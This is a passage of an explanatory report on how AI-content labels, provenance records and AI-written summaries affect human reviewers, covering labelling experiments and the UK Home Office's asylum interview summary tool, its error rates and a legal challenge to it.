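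A claims reviewer has more time than the participants in these experiments, and she can get the original file. If a photograph arrives as a screenshot with no record, she can ask the claimant to send the version on their phone. If the record is invalid, she can find out whether the cause is an expired certificate or a changed picture. None of the participants could do this, so the experiments probably understate how much a good record helps someone who follows it up.

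She will need to follow it up, because an accurate label is still weak evidence of fraud. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 claims contain manipulated material. Suppose that 20 of those 100 claimants leave in a record of an AI edit, and that 3% of honest claimants have such a record because they removed a number plate or brightened a dark room. (Both rates are invented.) The insurer then receives 317 accurate "edited with AI" labels, but only 20 of them, about 6%, are on claims with manipulated material.

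That share is lower than the invented detector's 15%, but each label may be much quicker to check. A detector's flag often gives the handler little information, whereas a detailed record can show her what changed. If she can compare the original image of the roof with the edited one, as Feng's participants could with the composites, she needs a minute to see that the hole was added. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a one-minute check is worth making even when the chance of a problem is 1%.

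The record helps only if it reaches the handler in a usable form. An AI system that turns a photograph into a line of text may drop the record or reduce it to the words "provenance verified". If the homeowner had doctored the roof photograph with the AI editor that supports the standard, and had kept its record, those words would be accurate. The signature would be valid, the file would be unchanged since the editor signed it, and the record would correctly list the AI edit, but the handler would never see that entry.

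## What happens when labels are missing or wrong?

Many photographs will reach an insurer with no label or provenance record, and the handler has to decide why. It may be that nobody edited the picture with AI, that someone did and then took a screenshot, which lost the record, or that no software ever examined the file.

Fact-checkers faced this ambiguity before AI labels existed. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues tested what happens when a site puts warnings on only some false headlines. They showed 5,271 Americans 24 headlines, half of them false. For one group, six of the 12 false headlines carried the tag "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The tag modestly lowered belief in those six. But this group also rated the untagged headlines, both true and false, as more accurate than people who saw no tags did, an increase called the implied truth effect.

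A perfectly logical reader would show it too. Suppose she gives a headline a probability π of being true, and believes that fact-checkers examine a share k of all headlines and never make mistakes. If the headline has no warning, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) raises its probability of being true to

π / [π + (1 − π)(1 − k)]

For a headline that a reader initially gives a 50% chance of being true, the absence of a tag raises the probability to 67% if she thinks checkers examine half of all headlines, and to 53% if she thinks they examine a tenth. The probability also rises in Pennycook and colleagues' model, which allows for mistakes by the checkers. The reader's inference is sound, but she will trust untagged headlines too much if she overestimates the share that checkers examine.

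The same reasoning suggests that checkers should also tag the headlines they have found to be true. A missing tag can then only mean that nobody has checked the headline, which gives readers no reason to change their view of it. Pennycook and colleagues tried this with another 1,568 people, using "FALSE" and "TRUE" tags, and the gain for untagged headlines disappeared and reversed slightly. That experiment asked whether people would consider sharing the headlines, so it is only indirect evidence about belief.

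The counterpart for AI labels is the implied authenticity effect, in which people trust unlabelled items more when other items carry labels. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* raised this possibility, calling it the "implied un-manipulated effect".

### Feeds with some labels missing

In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan tested for this effect in April 2025 with 877 German Instagram users. Each person saw 12 posts in random order, six with authentic news photographs and six with pictures generated or altered with AI. A control group saw no labels. For the others, three randomly chosen AI pictures carried a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place.

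The "AI-generated" label lowered those ratings by 0.27 standard deviations, and the "Misleading" label lowered them by 0.28. Ratings of unlabelled pictures rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much, or roughly from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. In Pennycook's first experiment, the rise for untagged headlines was about a third of the drop for tagged ones.

Whether the gain does harm depends on which pictures receive it. If only authentic photographs gained, partial labelling would make people more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, unlabelled authentic photographs gained 0.024, which was statistically significant, and unlabelled AI pictures gained 0.011, which was not. The difference between the two gains was not significant either, and Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was too small to settle the question.

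Even on a pessimistic reading, the labels did more good than harm here. Belief in labelled AI pictures fell by about 0.092 on that scale, while belief in the average unlabelled picture rose by 0.019. If both figures stayed the same regardless of how many pictures were labelled, the drop in misplaced belief would outweigh the rise once about 17% of the AI pictures had labels. A social media platform could probably reach that share, but an insurer might not, because dishonest claimants have a strong reason to remove the label.

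*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports the same effect from two larger experiments, in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. When only some AI images carried labels, the unlabelled content looked more authentic. The labels also made people less willing to believe and share posts with AI images, even when what the posts claimed was true. (Wittenberg and colleagues had found no significant effect on sharing.)

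### When readers treat a label as a verdict

The authentic photographs in Pawelczyk's experiment all depicted real events, so the experiment could not test a genuine photograph attached to a false story. A homeowner can commit insurance fraud this way without AI, by photographing her neighbour's damaged roof and claiming it is hers.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, included such posts. Their 1,354 participants, about half from the US and half from the EU, each saw the same 24 imitation social media posts and answered yes or no to whether they believed the main claim. The posts combined either a human-made or an AI image with either a true or a false claim, with six posts for each combination. One post, for example, paired a real photograph with the false claim that someone had seen an unknown species in Chernobyl.

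The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The control group saw no labels. In the labelling group, every AI image had an "AI-Generated" label in its corner. In the mislabelling group, two of the six images of each kind were mislabelled, so four human-made images had the label and four AI images lacked it. Both groups with labels read beforehand that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated.

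Höltervennhoff and colleagues set out three rival hypotheses before collecting the data. Labels might remind people to think harder about every post, which should improve accuracy on all of them. They might make people think harder about labelled posts only. Or people might treat a label as a sign that the claim is false and a missing label as a sign that it is true, without thinking about the claim itself.

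The table compares these predictions with the results. The percentages in the last column estimate how often a typical participant judged a typical post correctly. They are calculated from the rounded odds ratios in the paper's statistical model and combine the two groups that saw labels.

| Post | If people think harder about every post | If they think harder about labelled posts | If they treat the label as a verdict | Correct without labels → with labels |
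|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-made image, true claim | better | no change | better | 35% → 36% (not significant) |
| Human-made image, false claim | better | no change | worse | 72% → 68% |
| AI image, true claim | better | better | worse | 45% → 40% |
| AI image, false claim | better | better | better | 84% → 86% |

The results fell in two rows and rose in another, a pattern that only the third hypothesis predicts. The benefit was small. In participants' actual answers, people correctly rejected false claims with AI images 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. They also accepted more false claims with human-made images than before, which roughly cancelled out this gain. The labels also reduced belief in true claims with AI images, with no offsetting gain.

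Sensitivity (d′) therefore fell slightly, from 0.47 in the control group to 0.41 in the groups with labels. Someone who favoured neither answer would be right about 59% of the time at 0.47 and 58% at 0.41. The fall was only just significant (p = 0.046), so it is weaker evidence than the pattern in the table.

In the paper, the "signal" is a true claim, so a "hit" is a true claim that the participant believed. In the earlier claims examples, a hit was a manipulated item that the reviewer flagged. Swapping the two definitions leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of the response bias, c. The paper's average c was 0.47, which means that participants were reluctant to call claims true. In a claims office, the same tendency would be a readiness to flag items, and c would be −0.47. Labels made no significant difference to c.

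An AI label could not help participants judge whether a claim was true in this experiment, because exactly half the claims with AI images were true. Outside the experiment, assuming that labelled posts are false might be a reasonable shortcut. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could not find enough real posts that illustrated a true claim with an AI image, so they took false posts and rewrote the captions to make them true. Such posts may be rare, but the researchers searched fact-checking sites, which mostly collect falsehoods. The experiment is good evidence that people use a label about an image's origin to judge whether a claim is true, but it cannot show how often this would mislead them in ordinary use.

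Labels also do not always make people more sceptical. The Debrief describes a study in the *Journal of Science Communication* in which telling people that AI had produced a science post could make misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. This conflicts with Höltervennhoff's results for labelled false claims. The difference in subject matter may explain the conflict, but an insurer should not count on an "AI-generated" label to make its handlers more cautious.

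### Wrong labels

The mislabelling group showed no sign of having stopped relying on labels, even though a third of them were wrong. On AI images, its members accepted more claims than the labelling group did, both false and true. This is what would happen if they went by the label, because a third of their AI images did not have one. On human-made images, the two groups did not differ significantly, but each person saw only four with a false label, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

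Participants could hardly tell a faulty labelling system from a perfect one. Afterwards, 72% of the mislabelling group had the impression that some AI images lacked a label, but so did 67.3% of the labelling group, which saw every AI image labelled. For the impression that some human-made images were falsely labelled, the figures were 52.8% and 48.9%. The leading questions probably inflated all four figures, but they cannot explain why the two groups answered so similarly. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly affected participants' confidence, so a supervisor could not tell from a reviewer's confidence that the labels were wrong.

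The survey suggests that people can suspect a labelling system of mistakes and still follow it. Yet in the focus groups that Höltervennhoff and colleagues held beforehand, many people predicted that they would lose trust in the system if they noticed wrong labels, and some said they would tolerate no errors at all.

A laboratory experiment gives limited evidence of how people respond when a label contradicts the picture. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-made faces. Some faces had no label, while others were labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", sometimes falsely. Falsely labelled faces produced a larger P3 than unlabelled faces. Psychologists associate this brain response with revising a first impression.

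Mitrevska and colleagues conclude that the faces themselves gave viewers little basis for rejecting a wrong label. This is hard to reconcile with the result, since viewers could not have reacted to a contradiction without some cue to the truth. The cue may have come from the choice of pictures, because the only AI faces the researchers used were ones that people in an earlier test had reliably recognised as AI-made. A convincing forgery might produce no such reaction, and a viewer who shows a measurable reaction may still accept the label.

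The focus group participants worried more about AI images without labels than about human-made images with false labels. False labels are a greater concern in claims work, because they can harm a real claimant. An honest claimant whose photograph has an expired certificate could face the disbelief that Feng's participants showed towards true claims with "invalid" records.

### Real photographs that people take for fakes

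People do not necessarily trust unlabelled pictures, despite the implied authenticity effect. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 UK adults a news article about protests in California. The article had either the original news agency photograph or a closely matched AI version, each with or without a line below naming its source. After reading, participants could sign up for the publisher's newsletter. They then said whether they thought the picture was AI-generated.

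Without source lines, 47.2% of those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-generated, as did 45.8% of those who saw the AI picture, so people could not tell the two apart. With source lines, the figures were 42.9% for the real photograph and 51.6% for the AI picture. Accurate labels raised sensitivity only from about zero to about 0.22, even though they gave the answer. Nearly half the people shown the label "AI-generated image" said the picture wasn't AI-generated, although readers spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average. Some had probably never read the label, and others may have forgotten it.

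Each person saw only one picture, so there was no labelled picture beside it to make an unlabelled one look authentic, and the result does not contradict Pawelczyk's. It suggests that people have to notice labels before a missing one can mean anything to them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had explained the labels in advance and placed them on the images.

People who believed the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when the picture was real. Adena and colleagues conclude that trust depends on whether people believe the picture is AI-generated, not on whether it is. But they did not assign beliefs at random, and they asked about the picture only after the sign-up decision, so readers who disliked the article may have been more likely to say its picture was AI-generated. When the researchers used the random assignment of labels to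 isolate the effect of belief, they found that believing the picture was AI-generated lowered ratings of the publisher, but their estimate for sign-ups was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also used only one article and one scene.

### From news posts to claims files

All these effects are small. If labels made handlers accept three or four more of every hundred false claims that rest on a genuine photograph, no handler would notice the change in her own work. But if each claim were the size of the £6,800 roof claim, the insurer would pay at least £20,000 more per hundred such claims.

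The effect could be larger or smaller among claims handlers, because the participants were members of the public judging news, and nothing depended on their answers. Höltervennhoff's typical participant finished the whole survey in ten minutes, which leaves at most 23 seconds per post. Claims handlers have more time, and using labels every day might teach them the labels' limits, though they rarely learn which of the photographs they accepted were fake.

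The label also bears more directly on a claims handler's decision about a photograph of roof damage than it did on the judgements in Höltervennhoff's experiment. There, the label described how someone had made the image, while participants had to judge a claim in the caption. A news story can be true even if its illustration is synthetic, but a picture that a model invented is no evidence of a hole in the roof. A handler who treats the label as a warning about the claim is therefore mostly right when the photograph is wholly AI-made. She would have much less reason to treat it that way on a claimant's letter, because an honest person whose English is poor might have asked a chatbot to write it.

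Missing labels are more worrying in a claims office than in these experiments, because dishonest people, rather than chance, decide which AI images go without one. A labelling system that covers most AI pictures in general may therefore cover very few of the fraudulent ones. In the invented example of 10,000 claims, 20 of the 100 with manipulated material and 297 of the 9,900 honest claims carry an "edited with AI" label. That leaves 9,683 unlabelled claims, 80 of them with manipulated material, so the absence of a label should lower a handler's estimate of the chance of manipulation only from 1% to about 0.8%. If she wrongly believes that 90 of the 100 are labelled, she will put the chance at 0.1% and, by the rule of thumb used earlier, skip a worthwhile one-minute look at the photograph.

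### A "verified" field

Applying Pennycook's remedy here could mean adding a field to the case file that marks photographs as "verified" once they pass a check. No experiment described here has tested this with claims reviewers, so its effects on them can only be inferred. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest testing a "Human-made" label for the same purpose, and Höltervennhoff and colleagues point to YouTube's "Captured with a camera" notice as a way to certify authentic material.

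At present, a photograph with no warning may have passed the insurer's check or never gone through it, and the handler cannot tell which. The most likely benefit of marking every photograph that passes is that an unmarked one would no longer look as if it had passed, because a missing mark would mean that it had not.

The mark would also make claims without it somewhat more suspicious. Suppose that "verified" means a valid camera record with no edits, and that 40% of honest claimants can supply one, as can 5% of those with manipulated material, by photographing a screen. (Both rates are invented.) Of the 10,000 claims, 3,965 would then carry the mark, and five of these, or about 0.13%, would be false. Of the 6,035 without it, 95 would be false, or about 1.6%. It would make sense for the handler to spend her time on the unmarked claims, but more than 98% of them would be honest, and many would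 come from people whose phones are too old to produce the record.

This mark differs from Pennycook's "TRUE" tag, which meant that a fact-checker had confirmed the headline itself, so readers were right to take it as a verdict. A camera record confirms only where the file came from. Höltervennhoff's participants drew conclusions about truth from a label about origin, and handlers might well do the same with the word "verified", even when a genuine photograph shows the neighbour's roof.

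## What is known from insurance claims, benefits and asylum decisions?

The UK Home Office, which decides asylum claims, has given its caseworkers an AI summary tool and published some of the results. Like insurance claims handlers, asylum caseworkers use a file to judge events they did not see, but a wrong refusal can send a person back to the country they fled.

The tool, Asylum Case Summarisation, condenses the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. It does not recommend a decision. A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in claimants' home countries. According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, both run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools.

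The summary tool works on interviews, not on the documents claimants submit. Its record therefore provides evidence about false statements and omissions in summaries, but little about forged documents.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week pilots of the summary tool in the same two offices. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers had the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 had it and 15 did not. Over both pilots, the caseworkers with the tool logged 334 cases and those without it logged 95.

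Caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average, which implies about 72 minutes per transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. The times came from the caseworkers' own records. The Home Office chose the two offices because they were available, and the evaluation does not mention assigning caseworkers to the groups at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the caseworkers in each group.

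Of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase, 26 answered a survey. Most (77%) said the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% said it gave the right amount of information. The evaluation also reports that 23% were not fully confident in the summaries. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a critical briefing for Parliament, repeats this as 23% of caseworkers, but if the figure comes from the same survey, it represents six people.

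Technical specialists read each summary before any caseworker saw it and removed those that were inaccurate or missing information. They removed 9%, and those cases went ahead without a summary. This protected the claimants, but it also removed most of the errors that caseworkers would have had to catch for the pilot to measure over-reliance. The specialists may have missed some errors, but nobody counted how many of those the caseworkers found.

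If the tool produced roughly one summary per logged case, caseworkers would have seen about 30 faulty summaries had these been left in. That is enough to estimate the share they would catch to within about 17 percentage points. Test cases seeded with the same errors could have been used instead, without endangering a real claimant.

The evaluators instead asked 11 caseworkers about over-reliance in interviews after the second phase, and none felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because a person who has missed an error usually doesn't know it. The physicians who checked AI-drafted replies to patients also trusted the drafts, but missed most of the faulty ones.

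The pilots were also too short to test for complacency properly. The logs cover about three cases per caseworker in each phase, and by the rule of succession used earlier, three good summaries in a row would not give a caseworker good reason to stop checking. Caseworkers who have used the tool for a year may have seen a much longer run of good summaries, which would give them more reason to check less.

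### Why "no effect on decision quality" is a weak result

The evaluation concludes that the tool neither improved nor damaged the quality of decisions. This conclusion is based on a sample of decisions that assessors scored with Calibre, the Home Office's system for rating casework. A similar share of decisions passed in both groups, and no decision failed for a reason related to the tool.

The evaluation does not give the sample size. But even if the assessors had scored every logged case, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would have been about 11 percentage points.

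The effect one might fear is much smaller than that. If the 9% of summaries that were faulty had stayed in, caseworkers had missed two thirds of them, and every miss had made the decision fail, 6% of cases would have been affected. About half of those decisions would have failed anyway, for reasons given below, so the pass rate would have dropped by about three points. Detecting that drop reliably would take roughly 4,400 decisions in each group. Because the faulty summaries were removed, the true effect was presumably even smaller.

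The figure of one half comes from *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. Between April 2024 and March 2025, a period that covers both pilots, 51% of the decisions in routine samples were satisfactory. Another 42% were unsatisfactory but probably had the right outcome, and 7% were unsatisfactory and probably had the wrong one. The Home Office's target was 75% satisfactory.

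Calibre scores are also an uncertain measure. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated from Calibre data that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis of the same records gave 62%. Tuckett could not reconcile the two figures. The gap of eight percentage points is larger than the effect the pilot would have needed to find.

A similar pilot of the companion search tool compared 50 caseworkers who used it with 30 who did not. The tool saved its users 37 minutes per case. Again, the assessors found no difference in quality, and the evidence on over-reliance came from interviews. But the search tool gave references, and its users had to open the full policy document. The summary tool did not show where in the transcript a statement came from, because its designers had left out references to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said they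 saved little time with the summary tool because it lacked references, which suggests that at least some of them were trying to check its statements.

### Errors after the rollout

The search tool reached all asylum caseworkers in July 2025, and the summary tool went live in April 2026. On 20 April, a week before that launch, Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, told Parliament that the summary tool was not yet in operational use. When a member of Parliament asked about error rates, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, cited the 9% figure from the pilot.

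Home Office specialists later checked 203 of the summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed, according to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a news report from an immigration law network. In a second review, 30 of 56 summaries failed.

Open Rights Group divides the 30 by the original 203 to get 15%, and describes both 22% and 15% as significantly higher than the pilot's 9%. The comparison is less reliable than it appears because the specialists did not apply the same test. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, quotes the Home Office's description of the marking form used since the rollout.

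| | Pilot, 2024 | After the rollout, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at first review |
| Inaccurate statements | Grounds for removal | Fail if the consistency score is 2 or below |
| Missing information | Grounds for removal | Scored under "relevance", which cannot fail a summary |
| Not useful for getting to know the case | Not mentioned | Fail |

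The later test is more lenient on omissions, so a rise in failures is worrying. But specialists can now also fail an accurate summary for being unhelpful, and nobody has published how many of the 45 failures were for that reason. The real rate of misleading summaries could be higher or lower than the pilot's.

The counts are also slightly inconsistent. Illingworth reports that 139 of the 203 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 with no verdict. All summaries that fail or raise a query are supposed to get a second review. That would be 64 summaries if the remaining 19 raised queries, but 56 got one.

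If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the first-review failure rate lies between about 16% and 28%, whether the tool wrote 7,000 summaries or 70,000. The sample can therefore measure the error rate even if it is a small share of the total, which critics also emphasise. Open Rights Group puts that share at 0.3%, based on an estimated total of 70,000 summaries. The estimate comes from the roughly 17,500 asylum cases the Home Office handles each month, multiplied by four months. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote.

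The small share matters because nearly every faulty summary reaches a caseworker unchecked. In the pilot, a specialist checked summaries before caseworkers used them, but that step has been dropped. Open Rights Group says that summaries now have no quality assurance at all, which is too strong given the sample it reports. Catching errors before a summary is used now falls to caseworkers, and the pilot did not test how well they do this.

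The search tool gets even less scrutiny. Norris told Parliament in April that specialist testing of it was continuing, but EIN reports that by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

### Seven reports in four months

Caseworkers can report a bad summary to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months. The number of reports is not necessarily the number of faulty summaries that caseworkers caught. If the tool had written only 7,000 summaries and 15% of them were faulty, seven reports would be less than 1% of the 1,050 faulty summaries.

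Illingworth rightly rejects that reading, since people under-report through any voluntary channel. A caseworker who spots a wrong date can correct it in her own notes. Writing to the inbox takes time and doesn't help with the case in front of her. Similarly, the crowdworkers who had to type in a correction flagged fewer wrong values.

Another Home Office system shows how much error reporting can depend on the procedure for it. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, concerns Helios, a watch-list system for border officers that went live in October 2024. Helios had no dedicated system for reporting wrong records, and managers had told staff to leave personal details out of their reports, which made the records almost impossible to identify. In the first ten days, staff sent 87 correction requests to a team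 that could no longer act on them. The Home Office accepted that other staff might not have reported errors because they did not know how.

It later set up a temporary reporting system. By March 2026, officers had used it to raise more than 6,500 incidents, and the department had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. The errors in Helios differed from those in a summary, and a wrongly stopped traveller is harder to overlook than a missing sentence. Even so, a near-empty inbox does not show whether summaries are accurate or caseworkers are missing errors.

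### Does everyone read the transcript?

Ministers say a faulty summary should do no harm, because caseworkers read the evidence anyway. In a second answer titled *Asylum*, Norris (2026) says caseworkers are "required to read all evidence and case notes" before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers do not have to verify the AI's output against the source.

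A caseworker who reads the transcript after the summary could notice that the summary gives the wrong year for an arrest, but she is instructed only to read the transcript, not to compare it with the summary. She also starts reading with the summary's version of events in mind, and research on "looking but not seeing" suggests that she may open the transcript without taking in what contradicts that version.

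The rule and the time saving are also in some tension. Illingworth points out that the 23 minutes were saved on reviewing the transcript, and argues that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. The objection is good but goes slightly too far. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, and a person who already knows the outline of an account can read it faster without skipping any of it. The published results give average times but not how much of each transcript people read, so they do not show whether caseworkers read faster or read less.

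Asylum caseworkers have one advantage over claims handlers. In the inspector's survey, 73% of respondents said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts the interview also decides the claim. A caseworker who heard the account herself might well notice that the summary leaves out a second arrest, whereas the handler in the storm claim had no way to know that the October quote existed.

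That advantage fades with time and staff turnover. Open Rights Group calculates, as reported by EIN, that the average wait between interview and decision has been 29% longer since the rollout than a year earlier. Between April 2024 and May 2025, caseworkers left at an annual rate of 42%, typically after about 11 months in the job. When a caseworker leaves before deciding a case, the successor has only the transcript and the summary.

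Workload gives caseworkers another reason to rely on the summary. Of the 252 who answered the inspector's questions, 86% disagreed that their targets were set at the right level, and 84% said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their output. People with grievances may have been more likely to answer, but Tuckett found the same emphasis on quantity in the offices, where managers raised productivity targets in July 2025 although no office was meeting its quality target. These targets raise C, the cost of a check in the rule used earlier, because time spent comparing a summary with a transcript leaves less time to meet them.

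The caseworker's own loss from missing an error, L, may be small. After the Home Office changed its case-management system, it could not tell its decision-making offices the outcomes of appeals against their decisions, although it expected to fix this by the end of 2025. A caseworker who refused a claim because of a wrong date in a summary might never have learned that a judge overturned the refusal.

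Some AI-assembled material reaches asylum files without official testing. In the same July 2025 survey, 38 caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones. Inspectors found that staff had used applications such as Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in interviews and decision letters, though managers said they had dealt with these cases. A specialist who samples the official summaries will not see this text.

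It is also unclear whether the tools have made the system faster overall. Open Rights Group calculates that initial decisions per month have fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same months of 2025. This does not show that the summaries slowed decisions down, because there may have been fewer cases to decide. The number of people waiting for a decision had already dropped from 97,787 at the end of 2023 to about 58,500 in October 2025.

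### The legal challenge

Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026) is a legal opinion that the group commissioned from three barristers, Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, and published in March 2026. Its argument starts from the fact that the tools write new text. A search index points the caseworker to the claimant's words, but a summary replaces those words and may leave out a crucial fact. The barristers conclude that aspects of the Home Office's practice are likely to be unlawful. The opinion argues one side, for a campaigning client, and no court has endorsed its conclusion in the material published so far.

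EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims* sets out the opinion's grounds, several of which describe in legal terms problems that psychologists would call automation bias.

A caseworker must take all relevant evidence into account. If she relies on an AI summary that omits the claimant's second arrest, she has made an omission error and failed in this duty, even though she acted in good faith. If the summary gets the date of the arrest wrong and she refuses the claim because the dates conflict, she has made a commission error and based the decision on a material error of fact.

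Another ground concerns the department rather than the caseworker. Under the *Tameside* duty, a public body must make reasonable inquiries before it acts. The barristers argue that this may oblige the Home Office to investigate the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of discrimination, and whether a method without AI would save as much time. The department's obvious answer is its pilot, so the pilot's weaknesses matter legally. A court might accept a small evaluation as reasonable for a trial but expect more before a national rollout, particularly since the evaluation itself recommended a full study after deployment.

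The barristers' main concern is fairness to the claimant. They argue that claimants have a right to know that AI has summarised their interview and to see the summary. At present, claimants are not told about the summary or shown it. Turley confirmed in an August 2026 letter, which Illingworth quotes, that asylum seekers "are not specifically told" about the use of AI.

Showing claimants the summary of their interview would also be a practical way to check for omissions, because they know better than any caseworker what it should include. However, they have no reason to point out an error that helps their claim, and many would need a translation.

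The opinion also raises questions of data protection and equality law. Critics complain that the Home Office has not published its equality impact assessments. The Home Office says it has completed them and that they show compliance, but outsiders cannot judge this without reading them.

The Home Office has replied to the press in general terms. Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*, a reprint from *The Independent*, quotes a spokesperson saying that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that trained officials make the decisions. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the department said in October 2026 that the tools only help staff navigate interview records and policy information, and promised to publish updated evaluations.

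These replies are accurate but do not address the complaint in the opinion, which is about what the decision-maker has read. The barristers accept that a person makes the decision.

The Chief Inspector's office may examine the tools next year. It has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it chooses next year's topics, but would not confirm whether the tools are among them. Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office plans no independent audit.

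Claimants refused by the Home Office can appeal, so a judge may correct a decision based on a bad summary. But judges have begun to use AI summaries too. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges are allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot to outline cases and summarise bundles of evidence, with more than 104,000 asylum appeals waiting. Their instructions forbid them to use it for analysis. Even so, an appeal is a much better safeguard if the judge reads the interview transcript rather than a second AI summary, which could leave out the same passage as the first.

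### What the law asks of a human reviewer

The argument about the Home Office depends on the difference between rules about whether a person took part in a decision and rules about what that person did. This difference also matters to insurers and benefits offices.

Data protection law in the EU and the UK mostly addresses the first question. It gives people extra safeguards against significant decisions made solely by automated means, and in the UK the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement". A clerk who presses "approve" on every recommendation would probably fail that test. An asylum caseworker who reads only the summary, then weighs the claim and writes the decision herself, might well pass it. But on the barristers' account of public law, she would have acted unlawfully if the summary had left out a relevant fact.

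Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the psychology more directly. It requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and it names automation bias as a tendency those people should remain aware of. The EU has postponed these duties, and they do not bind the Home Office. Awareness also may not be enough, since it did not protect the medical students in the prescribing experiment.

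California has taken a simpler approach to medical claims. By law, only a licensed clinician can refuse care as medically unnecessary, so an insurer's software cannot do so alone. This rule does not determine how carefully the clinician reviews each claim.

American lawsuits against health insurers centre on that question. Patients suing Cigna allege that its doctors signed refusals in bulk without opening the files. Patients suing UnitedHealth allege that it relied on its subsidiary naviHealth's predictions of how long people needed care rather than on their doctors' judgement. Even if these allegations are true, they cannot show how often staff over-rely on machines, because the insurers' staff may have been following company policy instead.

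A related problem arose in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Officials reviewed applications that a risk model had flagged, but the system did not show them why. An official in that position can confirm or ignore the flag, but has no particular fact to check.

### Why insurers' fraud totals are not catch rates

Insurers face a slightly different problem from the one with the asylum tool, because they also have to worry about doctored evidence. When an insurer or a software supplier publishes the number of manipulated claims it has found, that number depends on how many there were and on how good its handlers are at finding them. If an insurer finds 80 doctored photographs in a year, its handlers may have caught 80% of 100 or 8% of 1,000. If it finds 160 the next year, the number of doctored photographs may have doubled, or its handlers may have caught twice the share.

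Surveys of claims handlers do not show how many forgeries they catch. Verisk, which sells fraud-detection services to insurers, asked claims professionals about manipulation at scale, but its survey measured their confidence. The closest figure to a measured catch rate is still the 11% from the lending experiment, whose three reviewers worked without AI summaries.

An insurer could use its own records to estimate roughly how many doctored claims it misses if handlers and a detector examine the same claims without seeing each other's results. Suppose investigators confirm 60 doctored claims found by the detector and 30 found by the handlers, with 20 on both lists. The handlers therefore caught a third of the detector's 60. If they caught the same share of all doctored claims, there were about 90 in total (30 ÷ ⅓). The two checks found 70 between them, so about 20 escaped both.

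The estimated catch rate of a third is probably too high. Crude forgeries are easy for both software and people to detect, so the detector's list will contain too many of the forgeries that handlers are good at spotting. The method also fails once handlers can see the detector's verdict, because the two lists are then no longer independent.

The Home Office could use the same approach on its summaries. Its specialists have a list of 45 summaries that failed their first review. If the caseworkers on those cases wrote their decisions before hearing the specialists' verdict, the decisions would show how many caseworkers repeated the summary's error and how many checked the transcript and got it right. The sample would be small, but it would involve working caseworkers and real errors.

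## Which ways of displaying AI output help reviewers find errors?

Some asylum caseworkers said the Home Office's summaries saved them little time because the summaries had no references. Adding references would probably speed up checking, but a caseworker can check quickly, feel confident and still miss a wrong date. The useful measure of a display is the share of wrong statements that people catch with it. A fall in that share can go unnoticed in experiments that measure only speed, confidence or overall accuracy.

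### The whole document, passages or an explanation

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three displays. They asked 162 American crowdworkers to check details, such as a study's location and findings, that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three short articles about threatened animals. Each person judged 15 answers, and on average 30% were wrong. A language model had written the wrong answers to be plausible, for example by moving a Scottish study to Alberta.

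Each answer had a button that opened supporting information beside it. A third of the participants got the whole article as a PDF. Another third got three paragraphs that a keyword search had matched to the answer. The rest got an explanation from a language model. These participants believed this second AI was checking the answer, but the researchers had told it to justify the answer.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
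|---|---|---|---|
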